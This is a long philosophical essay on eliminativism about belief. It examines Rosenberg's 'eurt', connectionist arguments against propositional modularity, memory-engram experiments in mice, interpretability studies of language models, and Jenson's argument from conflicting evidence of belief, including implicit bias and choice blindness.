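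Devitt also describes an "austere" eliminativist, who gives up truth and falsity. She can still assert sentences and criticise them, perhaps by saying that the evidence disconfirms them. But she has to explain, without mentioning content, why a piece of evidence counts against one sentence and not another.

### Whether science would fall with history

Rosenberg is reluctant to rely on deflationary truth because eliminativists want to say that neuroscience has got something right that folk psychology got wrong, and deflationary truth can't explain the difference. He doubts that robust truth can explain it either, because of puzzles such as the sentence "This sentence is false", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. He thinks that after a century of failed solutions, nobody understands truth well enough to use it in a decisive argument against eliminativism. This argument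 is not very convincing, because the puzzles show that something is wrong with our general theories of truth but give little reason to doubt that "The shop sells bread" is true or false.

His positive proposal starts from the fact that some theories predict more and more, with increasing precision, while others hardly improve. He calls whatever explains the success of the good theories "eurt" and whatever explains the weakness of the others "eslaf" ("true" and "false" spelt backwards). He doesn't know what these two properties are, and thinks eliminativists should look for them as scientists look for the cause of anything else. He takes assertion to be behaviour that evolution and learning have shaped because it helps people cooperate. He thinks words like "true" and "false" lasted because they helped early humans agree about things like where to hunt.

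Rosenberg's critics doubt that he can keep science while denying that sentences have content. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay argues that scientists and historians both need sentences that can be correct or incorrect about the facts, so if no sentence has content, science is no better off than the narrative history Rosenberg wants it to replace. Van Woudenberg points out that Rosenberg accepts historians' word that feudalism came before the Reformation, and asks how they could have told him this without conveying any content.

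With eurt, Rosenberg can at least say that he prefers neuroscience to stories about what Talleyrand wanted because neuroscience predicts what happens in the laboratory and the stories don't predict much. Eurt also helps him with another of van Woudenberg's objections, that if natural selection favours survival and not truth, we have no reason to trust the scientific conclusions of evolved brains. Rosenberg trusts science because it predicts successfully, not because of its evolutionary origin.

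But a prediction is a claim about what will happen. If a neuroscientist writes "The rat will turn left" and the rat turns left, we count this as a success because of what the sentence means. Someone who denies that it means anything needs another explanation of why a left turn fits those marks and a right turn doesn't. Rosenberg might appeal to how scientists use the marks, for instance to the fact that they revise their models after a right turn. But a community of careless scientists might never revise anything. To say that they ought to have, he again needs the idea that a sentence can be wrong about the rat. His critics are therefore right that he hasn't yet explained how science can be better than history, but they haven't shown that he never could.

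### A debt or a contradiction

Devitt thinks eliminativists need to provide both a very strong argument against folk psychology and a different way of describing, explaining and predicting what people say and do. In 1990 he thought nobody had come close to providing either, though some had tried. Quine had proposed a behaviourist theory of language, Paul Churchland had proposed a theory of meaning based on the brain's possible states, and Stephen Stich had described a replacement for belief that he called a "B-state". Devitt thinks these gaps make eliminativism implausible, but he accuses its critics of wrongly inferring that it is incoherent. He also warns realists not to be complacent, because they have found it very hard to explain truth and reference in scientific terms.

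Devitt and Rey add that if people have thoughts with content, this is a substantial fact about the world, and it would be strange if philosophers could prove it without any evidence. Lycan, who also defends beliefs, lists "cognitive suicide" arguments among the possible defences of folk psychology but does not rely on them. He thinks introspection and the usefulness of talk about beliefs offer more promising defences.

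The objection therefore shows that eliminativism is incomplete, not that it contradicts itself. But this gap is more serious than most. Chemists who denied that phlogiston existed could describe their experiments in words that both sides accepted. Eliminativists ask us to change our minds because of evidence, but they can't yet say in their own terms what it is for evidence to support a claim or for someone to accept it.

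Suppose an eliminativist explained, without using the word "content", what makes a sentence fit some situations and not others, and why people do better when they rely on sentences that fit. Even then, it may be hard to remain an eliminativist. Many realists would say that the explanation shows what content is, just as physicists discovered what light is. To avoid that conclusion, an eliminativist needs a theory that explains what belief and truth are used to explain, but contains nothing that closely resembles them.

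## Whether beliefs are stored as separate states

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) built a small model of memory that answers questions correctly but seems to contain nothing like a belief. They argued that if human memory works this way, there are no beliefs, but they did not argue that it does.

### Two reasons for one action

The argument starts from what Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are separate inner states, each with its own content and its own effects. They think people assume the same about desires. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do either at her office. When she goes there, she may be acting on only one of these desires, say the one to talk to her assistant. In that case her desire to send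 e-mail played no part, though it might have led her to go if she had not wanted to talk to the assistant. If one desire can cause an action while the other does not, they seem to be separate states.

Beliefs can be idle in the same way. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and he may have used one or both.

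People also talk of losing a single belief. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan thinks this needs qualifying, since someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. But she accepts that folk psychology includes something like propositional modularity.

Most earlier psychological models of memory fit this assumption. In a semantic network, for example, each fact has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing any other fact, and can check whether a search of memory reached that node.

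### Seventeen facts in one network

Connectionist models consist of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. Ramsey and colleagues trained one, Network A, to tell which of sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish were true. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs".

The network had sixteen input units, four "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. Each sentence had a code of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so that "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Each input unit received one digit. In a standard network of this kind, each hidden unit multiplies every digit by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the results, and adds a fixed number of its own, called a bias. If x₁ to x₁₆ are the digits, w₁ to w₁₆ the weights leading to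 one hidden unit and b its bias, the unit's activity is

h = f(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆)

where f squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the activities of the four hidden units. An output close to 1 meant "true", and one close to 0 meant "false".

A procedure called back propagation set the weights and biases by comparing the network's answers with the right ones and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the errors. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

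Every unit in Network A connects to every unit in the next layer, which gives 68 weights. With its five biases, the network has 73 numbers. The code for "Dogs have fur" contains eight ones, so 41 of these numbers affect the network's answer, and 33 of those 41 also affect its answer to "Cats have fur". No weight or hidden unit stores one particular sentence, and changing any one would affect the answers to many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur played a part when the network answered a question about cats.

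They then trained Network B in the same way, with a seventeenth sentence, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra fact would be one more node. Networks A and B differed in many places, and no single difference stored the fact about fish eggs. One could train more networks on a few more or fewer sentences, and each would have a different way of storing the fact that dogs have fur. These networks would have nothing in common that connectionist theory could describe and that would make them a natural kind. But folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports generalisations about them.

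Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if the best models of human memory turn out not to store information as separate states, then beliefs, like phlogiston, don't exist. Someone who is sure that beliefs exist can run the argument backwards and conclude that human memory does store information as separate states. Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor to be happy to do this.

### Whether people are like the network

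Network A is a toy model, and Dennett, among others, doubted that anyone could enlarge it to hold hundreds of thousands of facts. Critics also complained that such networks can't generalize beyond their training. Ramsey and colleagues answered that Network A correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although it had been trained on neither sentence.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the sentences follow a simple pattern. Every feature that belongs to dogs or cats has at least four ones in its code, and every feature that belongs to fish in the original sixteen sentences has exactly two. A network could get all sixteen right, and both new ones, by checking whether the animal is a fish and roughly how many ones follow. The example therefore shows that a network can answer correctly without storing facts separately, but perhaps only because these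 facts fit a simple rule, unlike the fact of where Henry left his keys.

Henry can also learn where the keys are by being told once, whereas Network A would need retraining. These differences make it less likely that all human memory works as the network does, but they don't refute a conditional claim.

### Looking for separate contributions

Another reply is that the network does store its facts separately, but in a way that is hard to see. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, but someone who knew the system could still delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues admit that such a hidden arrangement would seriously undermine their argument, but think their critics have to find one.

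In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel described a very simple network in which, as Egan reports, one can add or remove a single representation even though it is spread over the network. They thought that a fine enough analysis could identify which pieces of stored information had contributed to an answer. Their example shows that a representation can be spread out and still be separable from others. But if one can remove a fact without disturbing the others, it is questionable whether the network stored it in the overlapping way that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind.

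Others have suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the activity of the hidden units when the network receives that sentence. In Network A this pattern was 21, 75, 73 and 12, which differs from the patterns for other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues reply that this leaves out standing beliefs, since a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. One could instead identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so it is hard to see how Clouseau's belief about the train could affect his thinking while his belief about the hotel did not.

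Egan thinks it reasonable to treat occurrent beliefs as patterns of activity and explain standing ones by the weights, since defenders of inner sentences also need separate accounts of the two. She also thinks the 1990 argument skips a step, because a representation spread over many weights could still have effects even if no separate part of the network represents the fact. She compares a belief to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which causes the disease even though the complex chemical structure that realises it may have no special importance in biochemistry. The comparison is a good reason not to expect a belief to look like a unit at every level of description. But geneticists can identify the stretch of DNA that is the gene, which nobody could do for the part of Network A that represented the fact about fur.

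### Whether folk psychology needs separate states

Daniel Dennett and John Heil object to the other half of the argument because they think folk psychology requires much less separate inner structure than Ramsey and colleagues suppose. In *Two Contrasts*, Dennett (1991) calls folk psychology a craft and distinguishes the craft from people's theories about it, which may be false. The University of Hong Kong's *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism* gives the example of a pilot who flies well with a mistaken theory of flight. Propositional modularity could similarly be a mistaken theory about a good practice.

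Dennett imagines a community whose expression for being tired means "having fatigues". A scientist tells them that there are no fatigues, and they invite him to run round the block a few times. The scientist is right, but the people really are tired. The example may help realists less than they would like, because an eliminativist could say that beliefs are like fatigues, in that people who talk about them are responding to something real, but it is not the thing they name.

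It is also unclear who is right about what ordinary people assume. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) came to think that philosophers, himself included, had been wrong to try to settle this by reflection alone, and that it needed "some serious empirical work".

Someone who gives up separate states still has to explain what it means for Alice to act on one desire and not the other. The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it, a test that doesn't require locating the belief. Suppose a man sees a car crash and calls the emergency services. He would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but he would still have called without the belief that cats have fur.

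Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replies that Clark's test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so by Clark's test the belief about the train did not cause it. A similar difficulty arises when two children throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it just before the second would have. In that case, one can find out which stone broke the window by tracing their paths. Doing the same for Clouseau would require tracing something in his head, which Ramsey and colleagues say their networks don't allow.

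Stich also came to doubt that the 1990 conclusion would follow even if the networks were good models of people. Ramsey and colleagues had said that it is a judgement call whether a new theory differs enough from the old one to show that the old entities don't exist. Lycan would go on using "belief" for whatever information-bearing state psychologists discover, even if it had only a few of the features people expect. Ramsey and colleagues objected that by this standard phlogiston exists, because the word could refer to oxygen. Stich later withdrew the objection. He no longer thought a correct theory of reference could decide such cases, and suspected that "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. This would be a problem for realists as well as eliminativists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people are confident that "demon" refers to nothing, even without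 an agreed theory of reference.

### Sentences in the head

Realists can also accept propositional modularity and argue that thinking does not work like Network A. According to Fodor's language-of-thought hypothesis, beliefs are stored inner sentences. This makes beliefs separate, although different sentences can share parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defended this view by pointing out that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if thoughts have parts corresponding to "John", "loves" and "Mary", because the same parts make up both thoughts. But one could train a network to recognise one sentence and not the other, so connectionism by itself doesn't explain why people who can think one of these thoughts can always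 think the other.

But a programmer could also write rules for symbols that handled one sentence and not the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on connectionism notes, neither approach explains the pattern without further assumptions. The argument also can't show that no network could think systematically, because the brain is a network.

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The Best Game in Town*, rely less on this argument and more on experiments. They think studies of vision, infants, animals and quick intuitive judgement all point to representations with separate parts that can change roles. In one vision experiment, Alon Hafri and colleagues asked people to respond when a target picture, such as a phone in a basket, appeared in a rapid series. People mistakenly responded more often to a knife in a cup than to pictures with a different arrangement. They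 seem to have represented the relation "in" separately from the objects.

This is good evidence that some mental representations have parts, as sentences do. It is weaker evidence that beliefs are stored separately, since the mind could assemble representations with parts when needed from weights that store many facts together. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also allow that the mind may contain other formats, including some like those of neural networks.

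Not every belief can have its own stored sentence. Dennett's examples include the belief that sheep do not dissolve in water, which most people hold without ever having considered it. Defenders of inner sentences usually say that people store some beliefs and can easily derive others from them. Mandelbaum and Ballarini add that, on some theories, memory consists of separate fragments, and a person may have copies of the same belief in several of them. If so, Henry could lose one copy of his belief about the keys and still have the belief.

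### Memory traces in mice

Networks like A also tend to lose old facts when they learn new ones. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids this by using two systems. The hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns that overlap little, and the cortex slowly absorbs them into connections that serve many memories. If so, a recent memory may be stored much more separately than an old one.

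Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) describe how they reactivated one in mice. Neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, had been altered to make a light-sensitive protein when active. A drug in the food prevented this labelling until the researchers removed it. The mice then received shocks in a box, and the neurons active at the time were labelled. Later the researchers put the mice in a different, harmless box and alternated three minutes without light and three minutes with light for twelve minutes. The mice froze, a sign of fear, more often when the light was on. Light did not have this effect on mice that had never been shocked, or on mice whose neurons were labelled in a harmless box and who were shocked elsewhere.

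Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, used the method to give mice a false memory. They labelled neurons that were active while a mouse explored box A, where it received no shock. They then shocked the mouse in box B while using light to reactivate those neurons. When the mouse returned to box A, it froze more than control mice did, but it did not show the same fear in a third box. The procedure failed when the researchers labelled neurons in CA1, another part of the hippocampus.

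The trace resembles a belief in that it lasts, affects what the mouse does in one place and not another, and seems to misrepresent A as a place where shocks happen. But the labelled neurons are not themselves the false belief. They were active in A before the mouse had received any shock, so whatever made the mouse fear A must be a change in how they connect with other neurons. In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014) labelled neurons in male mice during shocks and later reactivated them while the mice were with females. Afterwards, reactivating the same neurons attracted the mice instead of repelling them. The neurons are therefore more like a representation of a place than a belief that the place is dangerous.

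Abdou, Shehata and colleagues (2018), in *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*, tested more directly whether memories are separate. They studied mice with two linked memories of frightening sounds, which shared neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The researchers could erase one memory completely without affecting the other. Strengthening or weakening the synapses specific to one memory changed recall of that memory alone. So memories that share neurons can still be separate, as critics of the 1990 argument supposed. But different sounds reach the amygdala through partly different connections, and there is no reason to think that each of the woman's many beliefs about the shop has its own connections.

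It is also unclear what else a mouse can do with such a trace. Clouseau can combine his belief about the train with what the butler said and use the same belief to plan a journey, whereas freezing in a box requires much less. The experiments show that some memories can be separate causes of behaviour, which is part of propositional modularity, but not that these memories have contents as specific as "The morning train is out of service".

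### Single facts in language models

Today's language models are connectionist networks that store many facts, and researchers can inspect all their weights. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to keep a running log of a system's propositional attitudes. In one existing method, probing, researchers train a simple program to detect something from a model's inner activity, such as whether a sentence is true, but they must decide in advance what to look for. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where facts are stored and altered weights in one layer so that a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, then found that the methods used to locate a fact were almost no help in choosing which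 layer to edit. Being able to change a fact by editing one part of a network is therefore poor evidence that the network stores it there.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether facts implanted in a language model behave like those it learned in the ordinary way, by checking whether the model used them in related reasoning and kept to them when challenged. Direct edits to the weights did badly. Training on many documents that took the fact for granted often worked, though less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how a model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity corresponding to Texas, and when they replaced it with activity corresponding to California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead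 of "Austin". In this case, researchers could tell that the model used a particular piece of information on a particular occasion. Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask whether Network A did this.

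## When what people say and what they do disagree

We can find out whether a woman believes that the shop sells bread without examining her brain, by asking her or by watching where she goes when she wants some. Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, argues that these two methods often give different answers, and that cognitive scientists should therefore stop using the category of belief. The argument doesn't depend on what neurons do or on whether memory stores facts separately. It is also narrower than Churchland's, because Jenson does not challenge the other propositional attitudes and thinks that people can go on talking about beliefs in everyday life.

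### Robust and fragile things

Jenson starts from the philosopher William Wimsatt's idea that a thing is robust if several independent ways of detecting it give the same result. Someone who sees water in the desert may be seeing a mirage, but not if the water also feels wet and quenches his thirst. Jenson's main example is molecules, whose existence some scientists still doubted at the start of the twentieth century. The physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen ways of working out Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole (a standard amount of a substance). The methods relied on phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, radioactive decay and X-rays, yet they all gave nearly the same number. This agreement persuaded the doubters, because it would be an astonishing coincidence if there were no molecules to count.

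Jenson adds the opposite idea, fragility. A thing is fragile if independent and supposedly reliable ways of detecting it give very different results, and nobody can explain the differences away. For example, chemists who thought that burning things released phlogiston expected them to get lighter. Wood did leave a lighter ash, but metals got heavier. Jenson holds that a sufficiently fragile thing does not exist. The argument about belief is then roughly this:

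1. If belief is a real category, independent ways of detecting beliefs should give similar results.
2. There are two ways to detect what someone believes, which are to listen to what they say and to watch what else they do.
3. These often give contradictory results.
4. Nobody can explain the contradictions away.
5. So belief is fragile, and cognitive scientists should drop it.

Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, points out that disagreement between methods is much weaker evidence than agreement. Perrin's methods were so different that they were unlikely to share an error, so their agreement needed some other explanation. But one faulty method is enough to produce a disagreement. If two thermometers in a room differ by ten degrees, at least one of them is wrong, but the room still has a temperature. Jenson's argument therefore depends on whether both methods in each experiment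 detected a belief, and whether it was the same belief.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In a study that Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, interviewers posing as market researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani report in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* that the pairs, from left to right, got 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. Nobody who explained their choice mentioned where the stockings were. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually "with a worried glance at the interviewer".

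Jenson thinks that these people said the stockings were different but acted as if they believed them to be the same. This seems wrong, since anyone who thinks the pair on the right is the best will choose it. They chose the pair they said was best. They were mistaken about the stockings and about what had led them to their opinion. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers are used to looking at everything before they choose, which makes them favour whatever they see last. Even if that habit caused their opinion, it was still a belief.

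Nisbett and Wilson's other experiments also concern causes. Students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight sets of words, memorising the pairs raised the proportion who gave the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason, and said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), sceptics about self-knowledge have confused what causes a decision with the process of deciding, and looking inward could reveal only the process.

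People are also quite good at explaining some of their choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine features, such as size and traffic noise, and then to say how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers also estimated these weights from the choices themselves. For the average person, the two sets of weights had a correlation of 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. With films instead of homes, it was 0.57. Observers who saw all of a person's choices estimated the weights less accurately than that person did, so the choosers were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. This shows that people can be right about why they chose something when the options really differ,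 though it doesn't refute the stocking study.

### Fudge, sweaters and alief

The psychologist Paul Rozin's work fits Jenson's argument better. Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986), in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, found that people reject fudge shaped like dog faeces and throw darts less accurately at pictures of people they like. They found many signs of this kind of magical thinking in all 50 subjects. Insight Cruises' *Rozin Disgust*, a set of Rozin's lecture slides, includes a study in which several hundred students rated a used but laundered sweater from 0 to 100. It scored 20 points less than a new one if an ordinary man had worn it, and 57 points less if a murderer had, though the murderer's crime could not have left anything on the wool.

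Jenson says that people who refuse the fudge behave as if they believe it is faeces, though they say it is fudge. Jenson makes a similar claim about people who will not put on a sweater that belonged to Hitler, but the contradiction in that case is partly a guess, since Jenson says only that some of them would probably deny believing in contamination if asked. Rozin and colleagues give better evidence in *Head versus heart*. They report that most Americans who react in these ways know that science doesn't support their reactions, and admit to them anyway.

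It is still doubtful that the man's refusal to eat the fudge shows that he believes it is faeces. A man who believed that someone had served him faeces would complain, warn the other guests and perhaps call a health inspector. The man in the experiment does none of this, and if he wanted to make more of the fudge he would buy chocolate and sugar. Nearly everything he would do fits the belief that it is fudge, though he doesn't want to put it in his mouth.

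Tamar Gendler introduced the word "alief" in 2008 for a kind of state that might explain this. An alief is, roughly, an innate or habitual tendency to respond in a certain way to how things appear. Someone on a glass walkway over a canyon may believe that it is safe and still tremble because of an alief. According to Gendler, aliefs generally don't respond to evidence as beliefs do. If the fudge produces an alief and the man's words express a belief, then the two methods have detected different things, and it isn't surprising that their results disagree.

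Jenson replies that beliefs often resist evidence too. In an experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them, at random, that they had done very well or badly. Even after learning that these scores were invented, the people told they had done well still thought they were better than average at the task. Jenson adds that training can weaken people's automatic stereotypes, so aliefs can change. Both points are fair, but they show only that the boundary between belief and alief is not sharp. Training also differs from evidence. A man may get used to oddly shaped fudge by eating it often, but one look at the recipe is enough to convince him that it is fudge.

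The other reply is that if aliefs explain what people do, they play the role of beliefs, and Gendler has no good reason to call the states people report "beliefs". This objection would be strong if aliefs explained most behaviour, but in these experiments the alief explains one refusal, and the belief explains the rest of what the person says and does about the fudge.

### Tests of implicit bias

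Jenson relies most heavily on the implicit association test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the version about race, people sort faces and words as fast as they can, using two keys. In one part, they press one key for white faces and good words, such as "joy", and the other for black faces and bad words, such as "evil". In another part, the pairings change, so that black faces share a key with good words. Most people are slower in this part, which Jenson takes as evidence of a racist belief. But when asked beforehand on a questionnaire which group they prefer, most say they like both equally.

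Jenson quotes a review by Kristin Lane and colleagues that compared the average preference for white people on the two measures. Averaged over two race tasks, it was 0.80 standard deviations on the implicit test and 0.31 on the questionnaire. A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. Both measures showed a preference for white people and differed only in its strength, so Jenson overstates the result by calling it "the widest possible variance". Group averages also can't show how often the same person's results on the two measures conflict.

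For that one needs correlations between individual scores. In 2005 Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues combined the results of 126 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between implicit tests and self-reports, which is low. Part of the reason is that the test gives unsteady results. Greenwald and Calvin Lai reported in 2020 that when the same people take it twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.5 on average. If r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of two measures, the highest correlation one can expect between them is

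√(r₁ × r₂)

If the test has a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire a perfect 1, the highest correlation we can expect between them is about 0.71, even if both measure the same thing. The observed correlation is well below that, so unreliability explains only part of the disagreement.

The rest may arise because the test and the questionnaire measure different things. The test measures how closely people associate faces with good or bad words, and people can associate things without believing anything about them. Most people link salt with pepper, and someone who has often met a racist stereotype may link a face with "evil" without accepting the stereotype. The questionnaire asks whom people like, not what they believe. Jenson answers that racist attitudes usually come from racist beliefs, for instance about intelligence. That may often be true, but it would need separate evidence, because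 how fast someone presses a key doesn't show it.

When people say what they believe, they may also be doing more than reporting what they take to be true. In *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, Westra argues that everyday talk contains two concepts of belief. People use one to track what others take to be the case, such as where someone thinks she left a marble. They use the other for commitments that mark who someone is, and English speakers tend to prefer "believe" to "think" when expressing these commitments. Westra's example is the lawn sign that begins "In this House, We Believe" and lists progressive slogans, which would sound much weaker with "We Think". So a woman who says she believes in racial equality may be declaring where she stands as well as describing her mind, and she can be sincere even if some of her reactions conflict with what she says.

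### Reasons for choices nobody made

In a 2005 experiment included in Petter Johansson's thesis, *Choice blindness*, Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times in the series, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they may have noticed but not mentioned until later, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Usually, people explained the choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the wrong face, such as dark hair when they had originally picked a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

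In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater treats results like these as evidence that people have no hidden store of beliefs and motives to report. On his view, the brain improvises an answer when people need one, and they mistake it for something they have found inside themselves. He compares real people with characters in novels. Readers can argue about why Anna Karenina throws herself under a train, but there is no fact about her motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks that even if she were real and had survived, her own explanation would be just another interpretation.

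Recent work suggests that people notice more than they say. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two similar computer experiments with 64 people in all and measured their pupil size, because pupils widen when someone is surprised. Participants' pupils widened after swaps, including swaps they did not mention. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs, participants correctly identified 65.5 per cent of the ones they had not mentioned. Some had thought they must have pressed the wrong key, and others that the swaps were part of the experiment.

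This figure comes mostly from the experiment with colour photographs, where people identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not mentioned. With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment, they identified only 20 of 68. A computer error is also easier to suspect than a card trick. Some swaps probably go unnoticed, but people in the 2005 experiment may well have noticed more than the 13 per cent they reported at the time.

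The effect also seems to depend on how much people care. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children who chose between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 per cent of the swaps. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, swapped people's answers to political questions in Argentina. People were less confident about swapped answers even when they had not detected the swap, but their voting intentions did not change, unlike in an earlier Swedish study. In a Singaporean study, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, being handed the wrong face shifted people's later preferences for minutes but not for days or weeks.

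So choice blindness is good evidence that people improvise when they have no settled view. Folk psychology does not imply that someone has a stored opinion about which of two strangers is prettier. It does imply that the woman has a lasting belief about the shop, which a card trick is unlikely to change. Chater explains such regularities by saying that the brain builds each new thought from traces of earlier ones. But if a trace leads her to give the same answer for years, and to go to the same shop when she is hungry, many philosophers would call it a standing belief. Chater may be right that the trace is not a stored sentence that she reads. That would make beliefs different from what people suppose, but it would not make them unreal.

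### One category or several

One of Moore's examples is harder to explain as disgust, association or politeness. Wendy Clements and Josef Perner told young children a story in which a puppet leaves some cheese in one place and someone moves it while the puppet is away. They then asked where the puppet would look for it. Of the children older than two years and eleven months, 90 per cent looked towards the place where the puppet had left the cheese, but only 45 per cent gave that correct answer aloud. For many of them, where they looked and what they said seemed to reflect different expectations.

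Moore takes this to show that beliefs are varied rather than fragile. On the accounts of belief that Jenson uses, a belief *typically* leads people to assert it and to act on it. A belief that guides someone's eyes but not her words would then be unusual, as a penguin is an unusual bird. This is a good reply to the claim that beliefs don't exist, but it could be used to explain away almost any result. Moore accepts that a concept this flexible may cover several kinds of state that scientists would do better to separate.

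Jenson imagines Sarah, a professor who campaigns for civil rights and argues in print that races are not biologically real. But as an admissions officer, she turns down a disproportionate number of applicants whose names suggest that they are black. Someone could say that she has two contradictory beliefs, perhaps in separate fragments of memory. Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks that believing something means having the right dispositions, would say that she is in between believing and not believing that the races are intellectually equal. Jenson objects that neither description helps anyone predict or change what Sarah does.

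This criticism of Schwitzgebel is misplaced, because a description can be accurate without being an explanation. Calling a man half bald doesn't explain his hair loss, but it may be the most accurate answer to whether he is bald. Jenson is right, however, that psychologists also want an explanation. He suggests that Sarah has an "automatic representation" of black people as less intelligent and a "control representation" of them as equal. Since automatic processes tend to take over when people are tired, she should be more biased at the end of a long day. Jenson calls this only a sketch, but experimenters could test its prediction.

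The two representations that Jenson puts in place of belief both have content and affect what Sarah does. Rosenberg could accept neither, and one of them, the control representation, is very like an ordinary belief. Jenson also compares belief with the category of trees. No group in biological classification contains all trees and nothing else, so botanists studying how plants are related do better with other categories. But trees exist, so the comparison supports the claim that "belief" is a poor scientific category, not the stronger claim that fragile things don't exist. Moore doubts that the weaker claim is true yet, because researchers who study what infants understand about other people still use the concept of belief to explain their results.

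Jenson recommends treating beliefs as useful fictions in everyday life. The experiments give little support for this, partly because psychologists look for situations in which people go wrong. Nisbett and Wilson said they had chosen their situations largely for that reason. On most days, where the woman goes for bread matches what she says about the shop.

This evidence best supports one of the five things people might mean by calling beliefs an illusion, namely that people often misreport their own minds, especially when they explain their choices. It gives weaker support to the claims that beliefs are less unified than people assume and that psychologists may need finer categories. It doesn't show that there are no beliefs. Johansson and Hall could say that people in the 2005 experiment explained their choices wrongly only by assuming that those people had preferred the other face a moment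 before.

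## What neuroscience finds where we speak of desire

Jenson aimed his argument only at belief. But the woman also walks to the shop because she wants bread, and neuroscientists have studied motivation in much more detail than belief. They can make a rat more or less eager for sugar by changing its brain chemistry, and find neurons whose firing depends on how much juice they offer a monkey. It is less clear whether anything they have found is the woman's desire for bread. People tend to assume that she wants it because she likes it, and that she wants it more than some things and less than others.

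### Wanting without liking

Many scientists used to think dopamine, a chemical some neurons use to signal to others, produced pleasure. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do. An experimenter can put sugar water straight into a rat's mouth and count these reactions, so this works even if the rat would do nothing to get the sugar.

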